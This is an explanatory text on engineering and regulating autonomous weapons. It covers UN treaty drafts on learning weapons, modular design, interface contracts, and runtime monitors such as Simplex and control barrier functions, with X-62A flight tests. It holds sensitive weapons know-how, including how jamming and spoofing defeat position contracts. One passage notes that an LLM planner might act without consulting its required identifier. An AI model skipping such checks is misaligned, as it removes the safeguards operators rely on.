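The fingerprint is useful later only if someone has kept a record of the model version it identifies. The record lists that version's parameters, training data, settings and test results, and the munitions that carry it. After a bad strike, investigators can load the same model, run it on any recorded sensor data and see whether it repeats the error.

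Regression tests check whether an update has broken something that used to work. The identifier described earlier, for example, labels 980 of 1,000 test objects correctly and makes all 20 of its errors in snow. After retraining with more snow pictures, it labels 985 correctly. The total doesn't show that the new version corrected 15 errors in snow but made 10 new ones at dusk, where the old version made none. A commander who has learned to avoid using the identifier in snow now needs different advice. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns Over Elements*, reports that some participants in a UN consultation that January wanted changes to AI systems to lead to new training and technical support.

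In a staged release, a few units receive the update first. A cautious force would first run the new model alongside the old one, with no influence on the weapon, and compare their outputs. A small first stage reveals common faults but usually not rare ones. If a fault appears in one flight in 500, the chance of seeing it in the first 20 flights is 1 − 0.998²⁰, or about 4 per cent.

Rollback means returning a machine to the previous version of its software, and it works only if the machine can still receive that version. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand. An armed force cannot roll back a munition that has taken off and lost its radio link. The enemy may also have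 learned to defeat the previous version.

### The UN clause on real-time machine learning

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS includes a clause on real-time machine learning, under which states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention".

Mission parameters are different from a model's parameters. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, describes them as the target conditions and scope of operation that people enter beforehand. On that reading, a weapon that hunts radars would break the rule if it learned to search a much larger area. But if its identifier learned online to score lorries as radars, the weapon would attack different objects while the operators' instruction, "military radars", stayed the same.

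Negotiators moved towards closing this gap. According to 한겨레21, the June 2026 draft covered target parameters as well as mission parameters, and required a human to make or approve any substantial change to them. In Human Rights Watch's statement to the group on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged delegates to keep the assurance that only a human could change these parameters. It remained unclear whether "target parameters" meant only the target category that people enter or also the boundary the system learns between, for example, a radar and a lorry.

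Acheson records that some participants in the January consultation were uneasy about the word "significantly". It has no numerical threshold, and small changes add up. A weapon that enlarged its search area by 2 per cent every ten minutes might never make a single significant change, but after two hours the area would be 27 per cent larger. Without any qualifier, however, a weapon might need human approval even for a trivial adjustment to its arrival time, and it could not get that approval while its link was jammed. A numerical limit measured from the values set at launch would avoid both problems.

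Türkiye gave its interpretation of paragraph 36(d) on 4 September, a few hours before the group adopted its final report. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye understands the paragraph to let a weapon act autonomously, for instance to navigate or protect itself, as long as it keeps to mission parameters that a person approved beforehand. This is fairly uncontroversial for navigation, since a weapon that could not steer around an obstacle would be of little use. Self-protection is harder to assess, because it could mean dodging a missile or firing at whoever launched it, and Türkiye did not specify which. Its interpretation does not bind other states.

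Accounts conflict on whether the clause reached the final report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The magazine 한겨레21 compared the June draft with the text published on 14 September and reports that the clause was gone. But Türkiye's statement on the evening of adoption treats 36(d) as a provision about mission parameters. Delegates met again after that statement to finish the report, so they may have cut the clause then. The following week, Austria complained that the outcome had lost important paragraphs and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Alternatively, the clause may have survived in reworded form, and 한겨레21 may have counted the original as deleted. The December wording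 is therefore not safe to cite as the agreed rule.

Neither version would bind anyone yet. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the review conference in November agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains unsettled.

In April 2021, France's Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, recommended that France renounce weapons that can change their own operating rules beyond the framework people have set, particularly the rules for engaging targets, and that act without any assessment of the situation by military command. This definition does not rule out a component that learns within fixed limits. The committee also accepted partly autonomous weapons under certain conditions.

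### When a modified weapon needs a new legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states parties to check whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews also covers existing weapons that have been modified. A full review after every retraining would be unworkable for a weapon updated every few weeks, but if retraining never triggered one, the weapon could change completely in small steps.

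The December draft from the GGE on LAWS set the threshold for review at changes with "a significant impact on their target identification, selection, and engagement functions" or on the weapon's anticipated effects. By 3 September the provision had become paragraph 38(b) of the draft report, and the United States told the group it could not accept the paragraph. Russia wanted to delete a subparagraph, apparently the same one, as redundant. The transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), also records Britain's objection that the wording called for a review of whether the modification complied with the law, when the useful question was how it affected the weapon's ability to be used lawfully.

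Brazil called the paragraph absolutely central. It also recalled an earlier American suggestion, which it thought might refer to substantial changes in the circumstances in which a weapon can lawfully be used. 한겨레21 reports that negotiators dropped the provision. The general provision on legal reviews was still in the text when Türkiye spoke on 4 September.

The American suggestion, as Brazil described it, would make a good threshold because it depends on effects, not on how much the software has changed. Lowering the radar hunter's engagement threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 changes one number and not the model, but the weapon may then attack many more wrong objects. Adding "command vehicle" to its list of targets clearly calls for a new review. The retrained identifier that improves in snow but gets worse at dusk is harder to decide. Its average score has risen, but an attack at dusk that was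 lawful with the old version might not be lawful with the new one.

A broad definition of the weapon makes the threshold harder to apply. Sari suggests in EJIL: Talk! that equipment which is not itself a weapon might fall under Article 36 simply because it may contribute to an autonomous weapon's targeting. If so, an update to a distant sensor could count as a modification of every weapon that might use its data.

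The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policy addresses updates. According to a Congressional Research Service primer, Directive 3000.09 requires new testing and evaluation when a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The 2023 version also requires a new senior-level approval if changes to a previously approved weapon's algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures create fundamentally different risks.

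Medical regulation offers one way to keep reviews from holding up routine updates. The US Food and Drug Administration allows manufacturers of AI-enabled devices to submit a plan describing future changes, the tests for them and their expected effects. Once the agency has authorised the plan, manufacturers can make those changes without a new application each time. Lawyers could review a similar plan for a weapon, with fixed test thresholds and a list of changes that always require a full review. But the plan would cover only foreseen changes, and an enemy's new tactic may require others.

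## Dividing the weapon into separate modules

Retesting after an update takes much less work if the update can affect only one part of the weapon. Engineers therefore divide the software into modules, each with one job and a fixed way of exchanging data with the others. Baras, Damera and colleagues (2026) complain in *IDDMBSE* that industry still plugs in learned components as black boxes and works out the safety argument afterwards. In a careful modular design, engineers instead decide what each learned component may affect before anyone trains it.

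### Separating the functions

The radar hunter has a learned navigator, a learned identifier and a coded engagement gate, which is the only module that can permit an attack. It also needs a coded flight controller, which follows the navigator's proposed route but blocks any turn that would stall the aircraft.

The gate applies each condition separately. If it combined them into one total, a score of 0.99 could make up for a target slightly outside the search area. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, call a limit that nothing can outweigh a "non-compensatory veto". They built software for engineering simulations and space operations in which learned models propose actions and coded rules check every consequential action before it happens. They argue that a learned model's confidence cannot replace this check, because that confidence has the same blind spots as the model.

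In May 2020, Fraunhofer VVS, a group of German defence research institutes, proposed applying the same idea to weapons. Its position paper, *Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Military Weapons Systems*, puts four groups of AI modules under a coded rule engine. The modules handle sensing, use of resources, assessment of the situation, and analysis of targets and effects. Developers would finish all training before an official body examines the weapon, and military staff would then set only the parameters for each mission. The institutes recommend that the official body qualify each module and the whole system, and test how the rule engine handles conflicting rules.

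One of their example rules forbids using a 50 mm weapon on human targets. The rule is clear and easy to code, but it works only if a sensor module, probably a learned one, has correctly labelled the target as human. The radar hunter's gate has the same weakness. It can enforce the time limit without relying on a learned component, but inside the permitted area and time, the identifier's score determines which objects the weapon attacks, even though the identifier has no authority to fire.

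Engineers can reduce this dependence by adding a condition that does not rely on the picture. For example, the gate could also require a coded receiver to detect military radar signals from the object. If the identifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of other objects, and the receiver wrongly confirms 2 per cent of those, only one in 5,000 passes both checks. However, the weapon would then ignore any radar that is switched off. An enemy could also raise the receiver's error rate far above 2 per cent by putting transmitters on lorries.

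Some developers respond to unpredictability by using machine learning for fewer tasks. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that develop AI for civilian use, not weapons. All six worried about unpredictable behaviour. The development lead at a small healthcare software firm had narrowed the use of machine learning and removed some functions, which reduced the number of unexplained results. The firm had been able to explain every faulty result so far. A designer at a large consultancy used its system only in confined spaces, while others relied on representative training data or on validating the model. Only one of the six reported narrowing the use of machine learning, so the interviews show that developers sometimes choose this remedy, but not that it is common.

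### Typed messages

Modules exchange typed messages. Each message has a fixed list of fields, and each field has a stated kind of value and unit. A position message might contain latitude, longitude, height in metres, the time of measurement and the largest likely error in metres. The receiving module rejects a message if a field is missing or holds an impossible value.

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units. One team's software reported the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds, but the software that used these figures treated them as newton-seconds. Each figure was therefore too small by a factor of about 4.45, and the spacecraft flew too close to Mars. If each message had included its unit, the receiving software could have converted the number or rejected it.

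Other fields prevent problems that are specific to learned components. If each score includes the time of the picture, the gate can reject a score based on a picture taken 30 seconds ago, because a vehicle may have moved since then. If it also includes the identifier's version number, the gate can reject scores from any version for which nobody has set a threshold. This would catch the mistake of using an old gate with a new identifier that typically gives radars a different score.

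Messages also leave a record. After a bad strike, investigators can see the position, the score and the gate's decision at each moment, provided the munition transmitted them or the recorder survived. But type checks examine only the form of a message, so a score of 0.97 passes even if the object is a water tower.

### Partitioned memory and processor time

Several modules usually share one computer, so a fault in one could damage the others even if they exchange no messages. Partitioning gives each module its own region of memory, and the processor's hardware blocks the module from writing outside it. A crash in the identifier therefore cannot overwrite the search area that the gate stores.

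Processor time needs similar protection. A scheduler gives each module a fixed window in a repeating cycle. In a 100-millisecond cycle, flight control might get 20 milliseconds, the navigator 25, the identifier 45 and the gate 10. If a cluttered picture needs 70 milliseconds of work, the scheduler suspends the identifier after 45 and runs the remaining 25 in the next cycle. The score arrives late, but the aircraft stays under control and the gate can still act on an abort command. Airliners have used this arrangement for decades under the avionics standard ARINC 653.

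The separation is less complete on modern chips. Processor cores often share memory channels, so heavy image processing on one core can slow down code on another, even though each has its own memory region and time window. Image models also tend to run on graphics processors, which are built for speed rather than predictable timing. Engineers have to measure the worst delay and allow time for it in the schedule.

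### Limited permissions

Permissions determine which data a module may read and which commands it may send. The identifier needs to read the camera and position data and send scores. It does not need a connection to the warhead or permission to change the search area, so a sensible design provides neither. The most dependable limits are physical. If only the gate's processor has a wire to the arming circuit, no software error elsewhere can send the arming signal directly.

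Permissions could also put the UN draft's clause on mission parameters into practice. If crews load the search area, time limit and target category into memory that no learned module can write to, a learning component cannot change them at all during the flight. However, an identifier that keeps learning during the flight could still change what it classifies as a military radar.

### Interface contracts and the composition rule

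An interface contract (A, G) consists of assumptions A about a module's inputs and guarantees G about its outputs. A module meets the contract if G is true whenever A is true. The contract requires nothing of the module when A is false.

Suppose the radar hunter's buyers want it to attack only military radars inside the search area. The identifier has a map of civilian radars, such as those at airports, and ignores any object that appears within 100 metres of one. The identifier's contract must therefore include an assumption about position.

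| Module | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | Satellite signals are available | Position error of at most 50 metres |
| Identifier | Position error of at most 50 metres | A score above 0.9 only for military radars |
| Gate | Position error of at most 50 metres; a score above 0.9 only for military radars | Permission to attack only military radars inside the area |

Under the composition rule, the whole system has the stated property if each module meets its contract and another module or the environment guarantees every assumption. Here the environment supplies satellite signals, so the navigator's guarantee holds. That guarantee satisfies the identifier's assumption and part of the gate's, and the identifier's guarantee satisfies the rest. The gate's guarantee then holds, provided the gate allows for the error by refusing targets that appear less than 50 metres inside the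 boundary.

The rule lets different teams or companies test their modules separately. It also allows a new navigation module to replace the old one if it requires no additional assumptions and provides at least the same guarantees.

#### How jamming defeats the rule

Suppose an enemy then jams the satellite signals. The navigator falls back on motion sensors, and its error can grow by 20 metres a minute. After ten minutes the position may be wrong by 250 metres. An airport radar now appears 250 metres from its place on the map, so the identifier does not recognise it as a listed civilian radar and gives it a score of 0.96. The gate relies on the same position and permits the attack.

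The navigator has still met its contract, which guaranteed 50 metres only if satellite signals were available. The identifier has also met its contract, because the assumption in that contract was false. Tests of each module against its own contract would have found nothing wrong.

The composition rule remains valid, since it applies only when all its conditions are met, and one was not. No module guaranteed the satellite signals, and in a war the environment does not guarantee them either. An engineer who reads "50 metres" in both contracts may easily conclude that they match and forget the condition attached to the first. Conn and colleagues propose that developers keep a database for each weapon that lists every autonomous capability, its internal parts and the external networks and inputs it depends on. An entry for satellite signals would at least prompt someone to ask what happens without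 them.

To repair this, the navigator could send its current error limit with every position. The identifier can then return "no result" when the limit exceeds 50 metres, and the gate holds fire. A runtime monitor could enforce the same rule. This makes the weapon safer but less useful, because an enemy can protect its radars by jamming. The repair also fails against spoofing, in which the enemy transmits false satellite signals. These signals are "available", so the navigator may report an error of 10 metres when it is 2 kilometres off. The contract should have required authentic signals, and the weapon would need some way to recognise them.

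A second source of position data would help, but it can introduce circular reasoning. Suppose the navigator corrects its position using crossroads identified by a learned component, which searches for each one near the location the navigator estimates. If the navigator's position is wrong by 300 metres, the component may match the wrong crossroads and so confirm the error. Each module's contract depends on the other's, and both modules can meet their contracts while being wrong. Engineers can use circular contracts safely only if they show that the reasoning starts from something true, such as a surveyed launch point, and remains true at each step.

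#### Contracts for learned modules

A more basic problem with the identifier's contract is that no developer can guarantee that a learned component will never give a civilian object a high score. A realistic contract would be statistical, for example that the identifier is right in at least 99 per cent of cases. The composition rule also works for statistical contracts. If each of four modules breaks its contract in at most 1 per cent of missions, then a breach occurs in at most 4 per cent of missions, whether or not the modules' failures are related.

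However, the 1 per cent applies only on the assumption that the inputs resemble those in the tests, and neither the other modules nor the environment can guarantee this under distribution shift. Baras and colleagues similarly criticise contract-based design, which they say gives sound guarantees about simplified models but doesn't fully capture the software that runs on the machine. Contracts are therefore most useful for the coded parts of a weapon. For the learned parts, they mainly show which assumptions somebody has to check during the mission.

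### Single networks and general-purpose planners

Developers could instead train a single network to turn sensor data directly into steering and attack commands. This is called an end-to-end design, and its main advantage is that no information is lost between modules. When the modular radar hunter detects a half-hidden object, its identifier might return only a score of 0.6. Unless somebody designed a message for that purpose, the navigator gets no indication that a view from the other side would settle what the object is. A single network could learn to circle the object for a better view.

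A single network is harder to investigate and control because it may not contain anything that corresponds to a position estimate or an identification score. Engineers can still put a coded gate on its output to enforce limits of place and time, but the gate cannot require an identification score above 0.9, because the network does not report one. Some developers of self-driving cars compromise by training linked modules together while keeping their intermediate outputs visible. This preserves a record of each module's output, but retraining may change every module at once.

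In 2023, the US military let learned software fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights over California. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, machine learning had long been off limits because of the high risk and a lack of independent control. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A served as a different kind of outer limit. They could disconnect the software, though they never had to during the dogfights. A small munition can't use this safeguard because it has no room for a pilot.

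Alternatively, a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, could plan the mission and call the other modules as tools. It could follow orders that no designer had foreseen, such as to search the northern valley first but stay away from a village on market day. It could also call the modules in a sequence that nobody had tested, or act without consulting the identifier. A written instruction to consult the identifier would not reliably prevent the model from acting without it, but a gate that blocks any action without a valid score would.

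| | Separate modules | Single network | General-purpose planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Loses whatever the messages leave out | Can use all the sensor data, if its training covers the mission | Handles unusual orders best, but needs more computing power |
| Traceability | Shows which module gave a wrong output | Shows only the inputs and the final action | Shows each call to a module, but the planner's stated reasons may be misleading |
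| Replacement | One module at a time, if the new one meets the old contract | Developers must retest the whole network | Modules are easy to swap, but a new planner may use all of them differently |

Grosvenor and colleagues report that their divided design did not reduce accuracy. In predicting the risk of collisions in orbit, a frozen learned model whose output passed through established orbital calculations scored highest of five methods, ahead of language models trained for the task. In separate airflow simulations, the coded layer raised one measure of quality by 13 percentage points. The researchers were testing their own product, and both tasks have an advantage that targeting lacks. The laws of physics can be used to check independently whether two satellites will collide, but the gate has no equation for checking whether the object in a picture is a military radar. Coded rules can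 check where and when a weapon attacks much better than they can check what it attacks.

For a small weapon with a narrow task, the modular design seems the better choice. The radar hunter loses little by searching in a fixed way, and its owners can set hard limits and get a usable record. The case for modules is weaker for an aircraft in a dogfight, where splitting perception from manoeuvre may reduce performance more. Even there, the network that flies the aircraft does not also have to control the weapons.

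### The US Air Force's reference architecture

A reference architecture is a standard division into modules that many products can share. The US Air Force has one for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Britain also has one, documented in the Ministry of Defence's *PYRAMID Exploiter’s Pack*.

The US government owns the American standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). In Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, distinguishes "flight autonomy", the safety-critical software that keeps the aircraft flying, from "mission autonomy", which directs what it does. A-GRA defines the interface that lets one company's mission software run on another company's aircraft. The Air Force published the technical standard in July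 2026, according to *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026).

By then the Air Force had tried the standard in flight. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, an announcement from February 2026, describes RTX Collins software on General Atomics' YFQ-42 and Shield AI software on Anduril's YFQ-44. Anduril's aircraft later switched mid-flight from Shield AI's software to Anduril's own. According to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the standard's official website, such swaps will take hours instead of months.

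The U.S. Air Force now buys aircraft and mission software separately. *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* reports that the service ordered both aircraft into production and chose six companies that may supply mission software, all of which must comply with A-GRA. Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI also won the first of two six-month competitive phases, and the Air Force plans to select a main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets the needs of the crews who use it.

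Flight tests continued through the autumn. Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Shield AI's software flew several of the jets together and carried out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. A YFQ-42 fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert, after a similar test of Anduril's jet in July, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that two aircraft of each type flew from Nevada to Florida in early December for their first large exercise.

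A-GRA divides the software at a different point from the radar hunter's gate. Its boundary protects airworthiness. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* says one reason for the split is that the Air Force can update tactics often without reassessing whether the aircraft is safe to fly. But the software that identifies and selects targets could sit entirely on the mission side of that boundary, where a faulty update might leave the aircraft flying safely but pursuing the wrong target. Whether to put a coded gate or a person between that software and the missile is a separate design decision. The Air Force calls the jets semi-autonomous. Trevithick and Altman report that Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett said at a conference in September that one thing to learn from the December exercise was whether "the button I push to say 'target'" works. His remark implies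 that a person will designate the targets, at least in the exercise.

Making modules easy to replace also creates more combinations to test. Six suppliers and two aircraft make 12 pairings, and if every supplier issued an update each month, there would be 144 new pairings a year. A shared interface ensures that messages have the right format, but two suppliers may calculate a score of 0.9 in different ways. The Air Force could install new mission software in an afternoon but still need weeks to find out how the aircraft behaves with it.

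## Monitors and limits that act while the weapon operates

New software takes weeks to test because engineers cannot list everything it might do. Runtime assurance avoids part of this problem by checking each of the weapon's actions during operation. A learning component proposes an action, and a simpler monitor predicts whether that action would keep the weapon within set limits. If not, a fallback replaces the proposed action.

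Some crewed aircraft already have monitors that take control to prevent a crash. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of its dive. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the incident and explains that such a monitor can work the same way whether a person or a neural network is flying.

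### The Simplex design

Runtime assurance for software goes back to Simplex, a design that Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* made it widely known. Simplex pairs a complex, high-performance controller that nobody can fully check with a simple, thoroughly checked one, and short decision logic switches between them. According to Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral student of Sha's, the combined system has the simple controller's safety and the complex one's features.

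Sha illustrated the principle with sorting. A new sorting program is fast but may contain bugs, while an old one is slow but proven. A short check tests whether the new program's output contains the original items in the right order. If the check fails, the computer discards the output and runs the old program. The final list is always correct, however bad the new program is. This works because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one.

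In the radar hunter, the learned navigator is the complex controller, and the simple controller is a coded routine that turns the aircraft away from a boundary and then flies it in circles. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety check doesn't become harder as the learned part grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when that part changes. This would save a lot of work on a weapon with frequent updates, but only in checking the properties that the monitor covers.

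Hobbs and colleagues advise against using a monitor where a simple controller could do the whole job, because a monitor adds parts that can fail and gives hackers more to attack. But where a learned component is necessary, using a monitor has become fairly standard. Grosvenor and colleagues cite aviation guidance and spacecraft research that both put learned components behind an independently designed monitor.

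### The switching algorithm

A weapon can be within its limits and still be unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer stop in time. The safe set therefore contains only the states from which the fallback can still keep the vehicle within its limits.

A monitor can test this by simulating the fallback many times a second. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues call a simulation-based Simplex filter, each cycle has four steps:

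1. The learning component proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the weapon's state after one time step of that action.
3. From that predicted state, the monitor simulates the fallback.
4. If the simulated path stays within the limits and ends somewhere the weapon can remain safely, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback starts now.

The monitor approves each action only after confirming that the fallback would work from the resulting state, so a safe path is always available, provided the weapon started in the safe set and the simulation is accurate. A small helicopter can end its fallback by hovering, but the radar hunter has wings and would fall if it stopped, so it has to end by circling inside the search area.

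Engineers can also calculate the safe set before the flight and store it, so the monitor has little to compute in flight. This calculation is often impractical for a complicated aircraft. Simulation works better for complicated aircraft and changing surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate as the simulated path gets longer.

### Where the fallback has to begin

Suppose the radar hunter flies straight at the edge of its permitted area at 50 metres a second. The monitor and controls take 2 seconds to begin a turn, its tightest turn has a radius of 150 metres, and its position estimate may be wrong by 50 metres.

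| Cause | Distance |
|---|---|
| Delay before the turn begins | 50 × 2 = 100 metres |
| Forward movement during the turn | 150 metres |
| Position error | 50 metres |
| Total | 300 metres |

A 90-degree turn carries the aircraft forward by one turning radius and leaves it flying parallel to the boundary. The fallback must therefore begin when the estimated position is at least 300 metres from the boundary. If it begins at 250 metres, the aircraft may cross the boundary even if every component works as designed.

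The 300-metre distance applies only at 50 metres a second. The turning radius is V² ÷ (g tan φ), where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 50 metres a second, a radius of 150 metres requires a bank of about 60 degrees. At 70 metres a second, the same bank gives a radius of 294 metres, and the fallback must begin 484 metres from the boundary. These distances assume still air. A tailwind of 10 metres a second would add about 70 metres to the 300.

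Jamming also increases the distance. If the position error grows to 250 metres after ten minutes without satellite signals, as in the earlier example, the fallback must begin 500 metres from the boundary. A crude monitor might apply this margin to every edge at all times. In a square area 2 kilometres across, a 300-metre margin leaves 49 per cent of the area for the search, and a 500-metre margin leaves 25 per cent. The simulation method wastes less space because it lets the aircraft fly closer to a boundary when flying parallel to it.

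Engineers have to measure the fallback's own delay rather than assume it. On the first test flight of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023, the automatic destruct system fired its charges, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function lets a monitor intervene gradually, without a sudden switch. Engineers define a function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The monitor then allows only commands that satisfy this inequality:

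∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The weapon's state, such as its position, speed and heading |
| u | The command, such as a rate of turn |
| f(x) | How the state changes if the command is zero |
| g(x) | How the command changes the state |
| ∇h(x) | How h changes with each part of the state |
| α | An increasing function that is zero at zero, which the designers choose |

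The first two terms add up to the rate at which h changes. The weapon may therefore approach the edge of the safe set quickly when far from it, but must slow its approach as it gets closer. At the edge, α(h(x)) is zero, so h must not decrease.

In a simplified example, h is the distance to the boundary in metres, u is the speed towards the boundary, and α(h) is 0.1 × h. The distance doesn't change without a command, so the first term is zero and the inequality becomes −u + 0.1h ≥ 0. At 500 metres, the radar hunter may fly straight towards the boundary at its full 50 metres a second. At 300 metres, it may approach at only 30 metres a second, so it has to turn about 53 degrees away from the direct line. At the boundary, it must fly parallel.

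If the learning component's command breaks the rule, the monitor substitutes the closest command that satisfies it. The example assumes that the aircraft can change direction instantly. A realistic h must account for how fast the aircraft can turn, so that an acceptable command always exists. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the main difficulty of the method is finding a large safe set with this property.

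### Flight tests on the X-62A

Tests on the X-62A, the modified F-16 from the 2023 practice dogfights, have covered both learned piloting software and automatic limits. Learned software first flew the aircraft in early December 2022, according to *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), a statement from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 flights by September 2023. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where they took place.

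Engineers revised the X-62A's experimental software overnight and flew it again the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. They could work this fast partly because the aircraft has a safety trip system, which disconnects the software if the aircraft exceeds set limits and returns control to the safety pilots. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the system let the team update the learned flight software and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. Simplex is meant to provide the same benefit, though the X-62A relied on a person as the fallback.

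In the dogfights, the X-62A came within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16 at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, a safety pilot would have had little more than a second to react. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the Air Force did not disclose who won.

These flights offer little evidence about targeting. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A's tests did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. Planners also deliberately made such tests easier. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a planned flight test of a neural network with a monitor, in which a fixed minimum altitude would rule out hitting the ground and no adversary would interfere. These conditions are sensible for a first test, but neither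 is guaranteed when a weapon is used.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed published test of barrier-function limits on the aircraft. In September 2024, a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits at 14 test points over five flights. The system mixed the pilot's command with a fallback, a level turn away from the boundary. The fallback's share of the command was e^(−βh), where β is a positive number that the designers choose, so the share was close to zero deep inside the safe set and reached 100 per cent at the edge.

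The aircraft stayed between its 18,700-foot floor and 22,700-foot ceiling and did not cross its virtual fence, but it exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to their simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands, and suggest a wider margin or a better model. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. A mathematical guarantee applies to the model of the aircraft, so engineers still need flight tests to measure how far the real aircraft departs from it.

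The paper doesn't test the same limits on a learned pilot in flight, but an earlier simulation did something similar. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network trained by trial and reward flew a detailed model of the X-62A towards another aircraft, and the monitor had to make it swerve.

Later work has moved closer to combat conditions. Bolt Flight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* describes flights in which the company's software practised evading missiles on the X-62A. Students at the test pilot school helped define the threats. DARPA plans to study combat between several aircraft, with incomplete information and changing conditions, in its follow-on programme, AIR. By autumn 2026 the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are uncrewed and so have no safety pilot aboard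 to take over, were practising tactics.

### Limits on area, time and number of attacks

The radar hunter can enforce its search area with a position estimate and a stored map, and its time limit with a timer. Like the boundary, the time limit needs a margin. If a dive takes 12 seconds, the engagement gate has to block any dive that would start less than 12 seconds before the limit. The timer should use the weapon's own clock, because an enemy who fakes satellite signals can also fake the time they carry.

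A munition that destroys itself in its first attack can attack only once. An uncrewed aircraft with four missiles needs a counter to limit the number of attacks, stored in memory that no learned component can change. The counter limits the total harm but doesn't make any attack more accurate. In the earlier example near a town, only 32 per cent of the identifier's alerts were correct. An aircraft that attacked after every alert would attack 2.7 wrong objects on average if it used all four missiles, or 0.7 if the counter limited it to one attack.

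Munitions without a radio link cannot share a count of their attacks. A commander who wants no more than four attacks cannot enforce that limit after launching ten munitions, and so should launch only four.

Simple limits can work on very different weapons. In October 1944 the American submarine *Tang* fired a torpedo that circled back and sank it. To prevent this, many torpedoes carry a device that shuts them down if their heading swings too far from the launch course. The device needs only a gyroscope, so it could also work on a torpedo with learned guidance.

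US Directive 3000.09 similarly requires autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time and area that match their commanders' intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further instructions from an operator.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Engineers use out-of-distribution detectors to identify when the camera's pictures no longer resemble the training data, a change that cannot be detected with a timer or a map.

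The simplest monitors are coded checks of brightness, contrast or sharpness. A light meter could have triggered a warning in the darkness where the detectors in Vinaykumar and Kamasani's experiment failed. But a contrast check could hardly have distinguished their simulated smoke from the dust, even though the dust hid far more people from one detector than the smoke did.

Engineers can also look inside the learned component. Before an identifier scores a picture, it converts the picture into a list of several hundred numbers. Engineers can record these lists for the training pictures and measure how far a new picture's list is from them. Another method is to train several identifiers separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

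Measures of how typical an input is can fail on unfamiliar inputs. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind tested models that estimate how typical a picture is. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more typical than their training photographs.

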